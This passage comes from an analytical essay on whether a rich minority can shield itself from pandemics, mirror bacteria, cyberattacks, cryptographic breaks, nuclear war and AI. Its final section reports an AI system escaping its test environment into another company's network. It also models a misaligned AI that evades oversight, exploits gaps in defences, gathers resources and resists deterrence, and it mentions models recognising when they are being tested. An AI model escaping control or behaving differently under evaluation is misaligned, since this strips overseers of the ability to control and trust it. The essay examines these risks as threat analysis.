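|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | March 2020 | July 2022 | About 50 | 10 |
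| Taiwan | March 2020 | October 2022 | About 850 | 36 |
| Australia | March 2020 | February 2022 | About 2,200 | 90 |
| United States, for comparison | | | Over 800,000 | 2,500 |

Counts of confirmed deaths miss people who died without being tested. Excess deaths, the difference between all deaths and the number expected from earlier years, avoid this problem. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that the world had about 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Australia and New Zealand had fewer deaths than expected over those two years, partly because their COVID-19 measures also almost eliminated seasonal influenza. Taiwan recorded fewer deaths in 2020 than in 2019.

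Unlike in 1918, an effective vaccine arrived within a year, so most people in these societies were vaccinated by the time the virus spread widely in 2022. Australia still had roughly 20,000 excess deaths that year, and Taiwan had more than 14,000 confirmed Covid-19 deaths. But even Australia's figure comes to fewer than 800 deaths per million, about a third of the rate the United States had already suffered.

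New Zealand and Australia suffered serious economic and social harm while their borders were closed. New Zealand's government spent about a fifth of a year's GDP on its pandemic response, much of it on wage subsidies, and the country lost the foreign tourists who had brought in around a fifth of its export earnings. Australia left tens of thousands of its citizens waiting abroad for flights home, and Melbourne spent 262 days under lockdown. Closed borders can't explain all of this harm, since countries that stayed open also had lockdowns and deep recessions. Taiwan's economy grew in both 2020 and 2021, and its factories kept exporting computer chips throughout, which shows that a society can keep most people out and still trade.

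Trade can still let a virus in. McLeod and colleagues suggested in 2008 that islands could go on trading in a pandemic if crews stayed on board. But aircrew need somewhere to stay between flights, and in spring 2021 Taiwan shortened the quarantine for airline pilots to three days. An outbreak among pilots and staff at an airport hotel came just before the virus spread through Taipei. Taiwan had recorded only 12 deaths from Covid-19 until then, and most of its 850 deaths by the end of 2021 followed that outbreak. In Melbourne, the virus spread from quarantine hotels in 2020 and led to about 800 deaths.

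*Failures of quarantine systems for preventing COVID-19 outbreaks in Australia and New Zealand* (Grout et al., 2021) reports about 30 such escapes in the first 15 months or so, roughly five for every 100,000 travellers. At that rate, a country that admits 20,000 people has a 37% chance of no escapes. New Zealand had about 7 million arrivals in 2019. If it had put them all through the same hotels, it could have expected about 350 escapes a year, nearly one a day. The real number would depend on how many travellers were infected, but quarantine clearly worked because few people went through it.

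A different disease could have defeated all three. If people could spread it for three weeks before falling ill, a two-week quarantine would have let many of them through. Taiwan had the earliest warning and began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, but a virus that had spread around the world before anyone noticed it would already have been inside the border. An attacker from the apocalyptic residual could also start an outbreak inside a closed country, which an accident in a distant laboratory can't do.

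Shielding a country from the same virus became harder as more contagious variants emerged. New Zealand stopped trying to eliminate the virus in October 2021, after the Delta variant had reached Auckland. By then the country had vaccines. Without them, it would have had to choose between staying closed for an unknown number of years and accepting most of the deaths it had postponed.

### "No one is safe until everyone is safe"

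The WHO and its partners used the slogan "No one is safe until everyone is safe" in 2020 and 2021 to persuade rich countries to share vaccines. Taken literally, it was false. Most New Zealanders were safe for two years while millions of people died elsewhere, and rich countries then used their money to vaccinate their own people first.

So and Woo (2020), in *Reserving coronavirus disease 2019 vaccines for global access*, found that buyers had reserved 7.5 billion doses by mid-November 2020, before any regulator in Europe or North America had approved a vaccine. Just over half were for high-income countries, which have 14% of the world's people. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospectively modelling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing on the COVID-19 pandemic*, estimated that sharing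 doses according to need would have prevented about 1.3 million deaths by then. The exact figure is uncertain because it comes from modelling a hypothetical, but it leaves little doubt that money bought protection and that buyers could withhold it from others.

The slogan was right about new variants. Researchers in southern Africa reported Omicron in November 2021, and within weeks it was spreading in the most heavily vaccinated countries. Vaccinated people caught it far more easily than earlier variants, though they remained much less likely to die than the unvaccinated. In an invented example, a vaccine cuts the risk of death by 90%, and a new variant lowers that reduction to 70%. A vaccinated person's risk triples but is still only 30% of an unvaccinated person's, so a rich buyer keeps most of the protection.

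Sharing vaccines would not have ruled out new variants either. Researchers first identified the Alpha variant in England, a wealthy country, and many virologists suspect that some variants develop during long infections in people with weak immune systems. Every infection, wherever it occurs, gives the virus another chance to change. If a minority making up a tenth of the world's population prevented every infection among its members, it would remove about a tenth of those chances, assuming they would otherwise have been infected as often as everyone else.

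The WHO Pandemic Agreement is an attempt to trade early warning of outbreaks for access to vaccines and treatments. The World Health Assembly adopted it on 20 May 2025 as a legally binding instrument, according to WHO, but countries can't sign it until they have agreed on an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return get rapid and fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that others developed from them. A rich country can't get early warning just by monitoring its own hospitals, because the next outbreak may begin elsewhere. The country where it begins may have little reason to send samples if it expects to get the vaccine last.

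The agreement's main text requires participating manufacturers to make 20% of their pandemic production available to the WHO, at least half of it as a donation. The other 80% would still go to whoever could pay. Negotiations on the annex have been slow. In a round of talks in September 2026, negotiators moved closer but did not reach consensus, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026), a report for the campaign group Third World Network. After another round in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the target for submitting the annex to the World Health Assembly.

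### What a population can buy in advance

Vaccines take months to develop at best, so a group that wants to survive the first wave of a new disease needs defences that don't depend on knowing what the disease is.

| Defence | Who benefits | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|
| Respirators for essential workers | The wearer, and everyone who relies on that person's work | Private |
| Clean indoor air and far-UVC light | Everyone in the building | Club |
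| Early detection | Everyone, if the finder publishes the result | Public |
| Vaccines | The person vaccinated, and to some extent their contacts | Private doses, with a public benefit |
| Refuges | The people inside | Club, until full |

A respirator is a tight-fitting mask that filters the air its wearer breathes. Reusable models with replaceable filters can be stored for years, and they work against any airborne pathogen. The people who need them most urgently are those whose absence would stop the supply of water, electricity, food or medical care. If a power station's engineers can keep working safely, its neighbours benefit whether or not those neighbours paid for the masks.

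Ventilation and filters remove germs from the air of a shared room, while far-UVC lamps inactivate them with ultraviolet light. The light's wavelength is so short that it hardly penetrates the outer layer of skin or the film of tears over the eye. *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (Eadie et al., 2022) reports that the lamps reduced live airborne bacteria by more than 98%. They may work less well in an office full of furniture and moving people than in a test chamber, and they also produce some ozone, which is harmful to breathe.

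Early detection means testing sewage, air travellers or hospital patients for unfamiliar genetic sequences. A government could keep the results to itself and close its border a week before anyone else, which would make the warning a club good. If it published them, every country would have that extra week to respond.

These defences don't have to be perfect, because an outbreak dies out if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Suppose an average person would pass a disease to three others. If clean air and masks prevent 60% of those infections, each case leads to 1.2 more and the outbreak grows. If they prevent 70%, each case leads to 0.9 more, and a single infected traveller causes a cluster of about ten cases on average, including their own. At 80%, the average cluster shrinks to 2.5 cases. A country with defences this strong can tolerate some infected travellers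 getting through its border. The offense-defense balance has a similar threshold.

### The bill for a tenth of the world

A minority with a tenth of the world's people and income would have about 820 million people and $12 trillion a year. The prices below are round numbers assumed for illustration.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Respirators and spare filters | A quarter of the population at $60 each | $12 billion |
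| Cleaner air in shared buildings | $100 per person | $82 billion |
| Vaccines | Two doses per person at $15 each | $25 billion |
| Emergency food | 90 days at $2 per person per day | $148 billion |

The equipment would cost about $267 billion, or 2.2% of the group's income for one year. Even if every price tripled, the total would be under 7%, and most of the equipment would last for several years. Closing the border would cost much more. If the group spent the same share of its income as New Zealand did on its pandemic response, the bill would be $2.4 trillion, nine times the cost of the equipment.

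The cost of respirators and filters depends on how many people they protect and hardly at all on how many remain unprotected elsewhere. A group with 1% of the world's people and income could therefore equip itself for the same 2.2%. Vaccine development is the main exception, since inventing a vaccine costs about as much for a million people as for a billion.

Smaller groups are worse off once trade stops, just as small landowners on Anarchia needed more wall for each hectare. A country of 5 million doesn't make its own insulin, transformers and tractor parts. Western Samoa's death rate was so high partly because the sick had too little food and medical help, according to McLeod and colleagues. Ninety days of food would last through a first wave but not through two years of isolation. Respirators would keep services staffed only if engineers and nurses were willing to leave their families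 and come to work.

The group also needs to live in one place. New Zealand could shut out a virus because it is surrounded by sea and its government could close the border. If the 10% group consists of some large firms and their backers, its members can buy masks and air filters, but they can't close a border because they live in the same cities as everyone else, send their children to the same schools and depend on cleaners and drivers who don't belong to the group.

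### Islands as refuges

If a disease were bad enough to threaten civilization, the choice of island would matter. *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) compared 20 island states by population, remoteness, resources and social stability, and ranked Australia first, followed by New Zealand and Iceland. The paper appeared online in autumn 2019, shortly before Covid-19 emerged. Australia and New Zealand then partly demonstrated that islands can serve as refuges.

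Boyd and Wilson asked where enough people could survive to rebuild a technological society, which would benefit all of humanity, not just the islanders. Island refuges are much less promising as a way for a rich minority to save itself. Australia, New Zealand and Iceland together have about 0.4% of the world's people, so a tenth of humanity could not move there, and a smaller group that tried to buy its way in would need the residents' permission.

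The islands also have weaknesses. New Zealand grows far more food than its people eat, but it needs fuel to farm and deliver that food, and it has imported all its petrol and diesel since its only oil refinery closed in 2022. Ships could bring fuel without letting anyone ashore, as long as refineries abroad still had enough healthy workers to produce it.

### Help for the attacker

The resources needed for shielding also depend on how many outbreaks the shield has to stop. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. These results don't show that the models would provide such help, but the report also found that such testing had become less reliable because models more often recognized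 when they were being tested. The tests may therefore miss dangerous abilities.

AI can also help defenders, for instance by designing vaccines faster. But an attacker needs to succeed only once, and a vaccine design protects nobody until factories have made the doses and clinics have given them, so AI's help reaches defenders more slowly. Respirators and air-cleaning equipment avoid this delay if people have them in place beforehand, which makes them a good purchase for a group that doesn't know whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

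### Mirror bacteria

So far we have assumed that people eventually recover or die, a vaccine arrives, and islanders can reopen their harbour, but a pandemic caused by mirror bacteria might not end.

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be an artificial organism with every such molecule reversed. None exists, but Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026) write in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to create mirror life in the next 10 to 30 years.

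In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had themselves hoped to create mirror bacteria, called for nobody to do so (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). They explain that immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, much as a glove fits only one hand. A mirror bacterium, whose molecules are reversed, might therefore escape many of the defences of people, animals and plants. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many of the predators that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. They fear that it could spread through soil, water and wildlife like an invasive species, and repeatedly expose people and crops to lethal infection.

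Quarantine, such as holding a ship's passengers for seven days, would do little against mirror bacteria, because migrating birds could also spread them. Adamala and colleagues expect that resistant crops and mirror versions of antibiotics could give limited or local protection, but that nobody could deploy them widely enough to stop the spread. A sealed refuge would have to filter its air and water and grow its food indoors for as long as the bacteria remained outside, possibly forever.

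Even a very good refuge fails eventually if it can never open. Suppose a refuge has a 5% chance each year of letting the bacteria in.

| Years sealed | Chance of no breach |
|---|---|
| 2 | 90% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 50 | 8% |

New Zealand needed its shield for a little over two years. A shield of the same quality would probably fail within a generation against a permanent threat. The group would have to keep reducing the annual risk of a breach, or learn to survive breaches, while its wealth shrank along with the outside economy.

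Not all scientists accept the premises. According to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), one scientist, Perrin, objected that the warning had neglected the immune system's capacity to respond and the many existing drugs that might work. In September 2025, the US National Academies held a workshop at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that grew out of the 2024 warning. One participant said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking, and another said that natural barriers might prevent anyone from making a self-replicating mirror organism. National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records these as individual views, not as a consensus. Adamala and colleagues also describe their analysis as uncertain, but the case for caution doesn't require certainty, because they expect few benefits from mirror bacteria that scientists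 couldn't get in other ways.

Prevention at the source has better prospects for mirror life than for most biological threats. In *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation argues that society can limit the harm when someone breaks the rules in other dangerous fields, but that one violation with mirror life could literally be the end of the world. However, people who want to cause such harm can't yet do the long and expensive groundwork without legitimate laboratories doing most of it for them. The rich countries that fund those laboratories therefore control a much larger share of this danger than of the world's resources, and they can protect everyone by refusing to fund the work. That advantage may not last, since Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes a warning from the United Nations Secretary-General's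 scientific advisers that further progress could cut the cost and widen the range of people able to try.

Since the 2024 warning, scientists have come to agree faster than governments have. Ireland, writing in The Biologist (*Danger in the mirror*), reports that several American funders have promised not to pay for the creation of mirror life, and knows of no group working on it. The UN's advisers, whose brief the United Nations University has summarized, distinguish mirror molecules, which carry little risk and may make good medicines, from self-replicating mirror life, whose risks they call extraordinarily high. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, observed that governments had yet to make firm commitments. It has since convened an international group to recommend some. Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* lists four co-chairs, including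 the president of the European Research Council and the head of a research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Shenzhen. Their participation matters because a ban in one country would not stop laboratories elsewhere.

The United States has gone furthest, with a policy issued on 20 July that forbids federal funding for research that creates mirror organisms (United States Government, 2026). Scientists who fail to recognize and report forbidden work can lose their grants and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy doesn't ban privately funded work, which would need a new law, and it only encourages institutions without federal money to adopt similar rules. An article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reported in September that no government had yet passed a law against such research. A private laboratory with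 enough money might therefore still be free to try to create mirror organisms.

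## Cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction

Like a new biological virus, a newly discovered flaw in widely used software can harm people all over the world, but it is much easier to get rid of because a patch can reach every country within hours. Eighty years after Hiroshima, however, no government can shield its population from a large nuclear attack.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Suppose a security team finds a flaw in a free program that runs on millions of servers. The team can fix its own servers and keep quiet, which leaves everyone else exposed, or it can tell the people, often volunteers, who maintain the program. Once they release a patch, anyone can install it, so the fix is a public good.

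A tool that finds flaws is different, because its owner chooses who may use it. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had restricted because of its hacking ability. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the partners came from industry and open-source software, and that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly patch the flaws they find in their own products. This early access is a club good, because members can look for flaws in their software before most attackers have a tool as good, while everyone else has to wait. Outsiders still benefit, because a patch to Windows protects anyone who runs it.

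Anthropic also scanned open-source programs itself and reported flaws to their maintainers. It lists these flaws in a public ledger, which the security company VulnCheck has followed critically. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) tallied the ledger in September. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) tallied it again as of 2 November, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported on the result.

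| | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers, no fix recorded | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

In eight weeks, the number of flaws waiting with maintainers more than doubled, while the number marked fixed rose by 15.

The ledger probably understates the fixes, because Anthropic updates it only occasionally and it omits flaws that partners patched in their own products. VulnCheck itself traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, twice the number that the ledger marks as fixed. Cornelißen compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's own figures and found only part of it justified. But Anthropic doesn't deny that people have become the bottleneck. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company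 had found over 29,000 candidate flaws in six months and that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of them.

Anthropic's new service offers free scans to projects that sign up, which leaves more of the checking to maintainers. By November, the developers of curl, a program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor flaws, and had yet to assess the other nine. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft checked the findings before sending them to maintainers, reducing thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

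In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, a defender who finds a flaw has thereby removed it. Glasswing suggests that removal is a separate step, and now a much slower one. A rich group that wanted to make the internet safer might therefore do better to pay for maintainers' time than for another scanner, and everyone who used the programs would benefit. The group could also buy help for itself. By October, Red Hat, a subsidiary of IBM, had fixed 400 open-source flaws through its Lightwell project, according to *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026), and it has opened the project's clearinghouse to all of its customers. People who aren't customers have to wait for a fix to reach them some other way.

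### Organizations that lag behind

A patch can make unpatched machines less safe, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw.

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, use "trailing-edge" for organizations that routinely fall behind, relying on old software, employing few security staff and installing patches slowly. The British government found that only 32% of UK businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

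Murphy and Stone argue that this neglect has been roughly rational. Skilled attackers are scarce and their time is expensive, so they have left most weak targets alone. In an invented example, an attack on a small firm has a 2% chance of earning a $50,000 ransom, so it is worth $1,000 on average. Nobody will attempt it if it takes $5,000 worth of a skilled person's time. If an AI system can do the work for $100, the firm becomes worth attacking, even though its defences are no worse.

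This was a forecast, and the evidence since then is mixed. By November 2026, VulnCheck knew of attackers using only two of the 442 flaws it had traced to Anthropic, so finding more flaws hasn't yet led to a matching rise in attacks through them. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) reviews dozens of arguments about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more and concludes that the subject has too many sides for one answer. It does note a lasting difference between defenders, which is that only large organizations can pay skilled teams to watch their networks around the clock.

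Money can buy a firm better security, but the firm is still exposed to breaches at the companies it is connected to. In 2013 criminals stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the American retailer Target after stealing a login from a refrigeration contractor. In February 2024 another group broke into Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments for much of the United States, through a remote-access portal that lacked two-factor authentication. In a survey by the American Hospital Association, 94% of hospitals reported financial harm from the attack. Even a hospital with perfect security would have gone unpaid. Lack of money does not fully explain weak security, since Change Healthcare's owner, UnitedHealth Group, is one of the largest companies in the world.

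Suppose a firm depends on 50 suppliers and each has a 2% chance per year of a serious breach. The chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, whatever the firm spends on its own network. Not every breach at a supplier harms its customers, and a firm with enough money can reduce the risk by restricting what each supplier's login can access, keeping a second supplier in reserve, or paying the existing one to improve its security.

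Shared suppliers can spread protection too. Murphy and Stone point out that some of the best-defended companies' security spending also protects people who use Apple's devices or run their services on Google's infrastructure. A small firm that moves its email to a large provider gets much of that provider's security without hiring anyone.

### A flaw in the internet's cryptography

Every firm and its suppliers also depend on the same mathematics. When a browser connects to a bank, public-key cryptography lets them agree on a secret key over an open line and lets the bank prove its identity. The most common methods rely on problems, such as factoring very large numbers, that nobody knew how to solve in a useful amount of time.

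On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and are not publishing their methods. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public. The findings also don't affect the newer post-quantum standards, which the US standards agency, NIST, adopted to withstand future quantum computers. Those standards use different mathematics.

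A day later, the affected standards still had not been publicly identified. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, noted that neither the companies nor the government had said whether the findings weaken those standards or break them completely. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collected unconfirmed guesses from outside experts, several of whom suspected elliptic-curve methods, which much of the web uses.

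On 30 November Anthropic had also published papers on lattices, the branch of mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the method poses no practical danger, although Anthropic is now slightly less confident in the two standards over the long run. NIST (2026) assessed the research and remained confident in its standards. The advice to switch therefore stands, though the replacement looks slightly less secure than before.

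For now, the details of the undisclosed weaknesses are another club good. The two companies and parts of the US government have them. Soghoian writes that Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, received a briefing, and that the people who know are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy. Those who have the details can decide which of their systems to replace first, while everyone else has to work from hints. The details are secret for a reason, since publishing them would help attackers as well as defenders, but the secrecy may not last. The two companies pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research.

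The organizations with the most money and skill are switching fastest. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. Cloudflare (2026) has moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) describes the timetable NIST published in October, which would have allowed the old methods until 2035, with earlier milestones for federal agencies. NIST now says it will bring those dates forward. On 2 December the NSA, the US agency that breaks codes and protects government communications, and two other agencies urged a quick upgrade but said there was no immediate and widespread threat. An executive at Keyfactor, a company in the business, told Otto that the switch would be hardest for operators of critical infrastructure and others short of money and staff.

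An organization that switches everything it owns has still protected only part of what it cares about, for three reasons.

If a bank has upgraded to post-quantum key exchange and a customer's old phone has not, they must use the old method or not connect. Many connections also pass through a company in the middle, such as Cloudflare. In September about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare used post-quantum key exchange, but only about 15% of its customers' servers supported it, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026). A person with an up-to-date browser therefore can't assume that the whole route is safe, though the figures don't show what share of visits lost protection halfway, because one counts requests and the other counts servers.

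Other organizations also hold copies of a firm's information. The government and the firm's accountants have its tax records, and hospitals and insurers have its employees' medical records. Each copy is only as safe as the organization that keeps it, so an attacker can target whichever one is slowest to switch to better defenses. This is close to Hirshleifer's weakest-link model.

Switching to post-quantum encryption does not protect messages that have already been intercepted. A copy recorded in 2024 keeps the encryption it had then. *NSA Urges Immediate Move to Post-Quantum Encryption After AI Cryptography Warnings* (Faisal, 2026) reports the agency's warning that adversaries already collect encrypted data to read later.

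A few large suppliers can handle much of the switch to post-quantum cryptography for everyone else. Eight of them, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). When such companies update phones, browsers and cloud services, hundreds of millions of people switch without noticing. But the eight didn't commit to a common deadline, and they can't update a water company's twenty-year-old control system.

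A breach of cryptography can be ruinous, but most victims can recover by reissuing cards, restoring backups and paying for the damage, whereas far less could be recovered after a nuclear war.

### What missile defence can stop

The blast, heat and most of the fallout from nuclear weapons strike the target and places downwind, so people elsewhere can avoid most of this harm. But smoke from burning cities may dim the sun even over countries that had no part in the war.

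Missile defence protects only against the blast, and it is a club good on a national scale. The United States has 44 interceptors in service against intercontinental missiles, based in Alaska and California and built with North Korea in mind. They have hit their targets in a little over half of their intercept tests, all of which were scripted. Firing four interceptors at each warhead would use up all 44 on 11 warheads, and Russia deploys about 1,700 strategic warheads. If each interceptor independently had a 50% chance of a hit, a warhead would get past all four about 6% of the time, and the chance that at least one of the 11 got through would be roughly even.

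In 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger system, now called Golden Dome, partly based in space. He put its cost at $175 billion and said it would be ready in about three years. Other estimates vary with what the system has to do.

| Estimate | What the money would buy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump, May 2025 | The whole system | $175 billion |
| Congressional Budget Office, May 2025 | Space-based interceptors able to stop one or two North Korean missiles | $161–542 billion over 20 years |
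| Todd Harrison, American Enterprise Institute, September 2025 | Whole systems, from limited to very ambitious | $252 billion to $3.6 trillion over 20 years |

Space-based interceptors are expensive because satellites keep moving. A missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, and at any moment nearly all the interceptors are elsewhere in the world. A study group of the American Physical Society estimated in 2025 that a constellation would need about 16,000 interceptors to try to stop ten solid-fuel missiles launched in quick succession, or 1,600 for each missile. At that ratio, an opponent can overwhelm the defense by building a few more missiles.

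A missile defence that is good enough against conventional warheads can be almost worthless against nuclear ones, because the defender can tolerate far fewer failures. In June 2025 Iran fired roughly 550 ballistic missiles at Israel, whose government said it had stopped 86% of those it tried to intercept. Dozens got through and about 30 people in Israel died, but the country kept functioning. If the missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the same success rate would have meant the end of Israel as a functioning society.

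### Famine in countries nobody attacked

A country that stays out of a nuclear war, or stops every warhead aimed at it, may still go hungry. According to the theory of nuclear winter, soot from burning cities rises above the clouds if the fires are intense enough, and rain can't wash it out there. Sunlight heats the dark particles and lifts them higher. Winds spread them around the world, temperatures drop, and harvests fail for several years.

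Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022, *Nature Food*) simulated these steps with models of climate, crops and fisheries. They assumed that international trade in food stops and that each country gives as many people as it can just enough food to stay alive.

| War | Soot | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
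| India and Pakistan, 250 larger weapons | 37 million tonnes | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| United States, Russia and their allies, 4,400 weapons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the largest war, about 15 people die of hunger for each one killed in the attacks, and most of those who starve live in countries that no weapon hit.

Australia and New Zealand fare best. They are far from the likely targets, the southern hemisphere cools less, and they grow much more food than they eat. Boyd and Wilson, who had ranked islands as refuges from pandemics, also studied this danger and found that Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu could probably keep feeding themselves too. None of these places is safe because it is rich. Vanuatu is poor, while rich countries such as Japan and Britain, which import much of their food, do badly in the models.

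Scientists disagree most about whether the soot would rise high enough to change the climate much. In 2018, Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a regional war and found that too little soot reached the upper atmosphere to do so. Robock and others replied that the Los Alamos team had modelled a suburb with little to burn and had stopped the simulation too early. A team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory later found that the outcome depends heavily on how much fuel a city contains, which nobody has measured well for the cities in question.

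Evidence from real fires is mixed. In 1991 some scientists expected smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells to cool much of Asia, but the smoke stayed low and rain soon washed it out. In 2017 smoke from forest fires in western Canada reached the stratosphere, and sunlight lifted it about ten kilometres further over two months, as the theory predicts. A committee of the US National Academies reported in 2025 that serious gaps in knowledge remained at every stage, from the fuel in cities to the food supply. The death tolls in the table are therefore estimates of what would happen if all that soot rose into the stratosphere, not forecasts.

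The assumptions about food are also open to challenge. Researchers associated with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a nonprofit, found that countries could prevent most of the famine by keeping trade open, feeding people the grain now fed to livestock, and quickly expanding production of foods that need little sunlight or warmth, such as seaweed. This looks physically possible, but governments might not keep exporting food. In 2008, during a far milder shortage, several big rice exporters restricted sales to protect their own people, and the world price roughly tripled within months.

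Whether the war would harm everyone depends on how high the soot rises, which is disputed. A minority that keeps out of the war would lose little besides trade if the soot stays low, but would need stored food if it rises. At the price of $2 per person per day used for the pandemic stores, two years of food for a tenth of the world's people would cost about $1.2 trillion, or 10% of the group's income for one year. Five years of food would cost $3 trillion. The group would have to buy the food gradually to avoid driving up prices, store it before the war, and guard it from hungry neighbours.

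Preventing a nuclear war at the source means restraining the nine governments that have nuclear weapons, rather than thousands of laboratories or millions of computers. Most minorities have little influence over those governments.

### Weapons nobody has invented yet

A defender can buy protection only against an attack it can foresee. Engineers could design the missile interceptors in Alaska because they knew roughly what a North Korean missile looks like and how fast it flies. No amount of money spent in 1930 would have bought protection from an atomic bomb, because nobody yet knew that uranium could sustain a chain reaction.

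But a defender can sometimes prepare for a kind of harm without foreseeing the weapon that causes it. This is easier because the kinds of harm, such as shortages of food, air, water or power, are limited in number. Stored food helps whether a war, an asteroid or a volcano darkens the sky. The 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia ruined harvests in Europe and North America the following summer, and stored grain would have fed a household that didn't know the cause.

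NIST and others spent years preparing new cryptographic standards because they expected quantum computers to break the old ones. No quantum computer can do that yet, but when AI systems found weaknesses in the old standards by another route, the replacements were ready. This was partly luck, because the weaknesses could have been in the new mathematics instead, and the lattice papers show that researchers are finding some there too. According to the companies, the flaws had been in the mathematics all along, so every organization that paid for the old protection was vulnerable in a way that neither it nor the seller could see.

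Otto reports that the government's guidance treats the ability to replace a system's cryptography as at least as important as its strength. A group can buy this readiness without knowing what will fail. It needs a list of where each method is used, equipment that accepts updates, and people who have practised making the change. The same reasoning supports keeping spare factories and laboratories that can work on an unfamiliar disease. But these preparations help only after the first damage has revealed the danger, so they are useless against a weapon whose first use leaves nobody to respond.

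## A misaligned AI system released by someone else

Suppose the group with a tenth of the world's resources has built AI systems that are intent-aligned, meaning they try to do what the people directing them want. A company outside the group then releases an equally capable system that pursues goals nobody intended. The group's alignment work made only its own systems safe, so it now has to rely on shielding itself from the company's system. Its best tool for this may be its own AI.

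Something like this has already happened on a small scale. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an AI system broke out of its test environment and into the network of another company, Hugging Face. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, identified the system as a combination of OpenAI models, one of them unreleased.

### How it differs from a pathogen

Unlike a virus, a misaligned AI system could look for gaps in the defenses against it. A respirator protects against any airborne virus because the virus can't respond by switching to the water supply. Covid-19 entered Taiwan after the government had shortened the quarantine for airline pilots, but nobody had deliberately exploited that change. A capable opponent would compare all the rules and exploit the weakest, much as terrorists responded to fortified embassies by attacking diplomats outside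 them.

An AI system can also gather resources, by earning money or stealing it. As before, a defender who spends D holds out against an attacker who spends A if D ≥ kA. Suppose k is 5 and the misaligned system starts with 0.1% of the world's resources. A group with 10% is safe until the system has 2%, and if the system doubles its holdings every month, it gets there in a little over four months. Doubling the group's share to 20% would keep it safe for only one more month, whereas stopping the system on the first day would take only 0.5% of the world's resources. A disease outbreak also grows exponentially, but it slows down as it runs out of people to infect, while nobody knows where an AI system's growth would stop.

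Such a system may also be impossible to deter. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, notes that defence planners have always prepared for human enemies, who can see a threat and change their behaviour to avoid it. An AI system outside human control might not respond to threats this way. Once it could copy itself and secure its own computers and energy, sanctions, lawsuits and even bombs might lose much of their effect.

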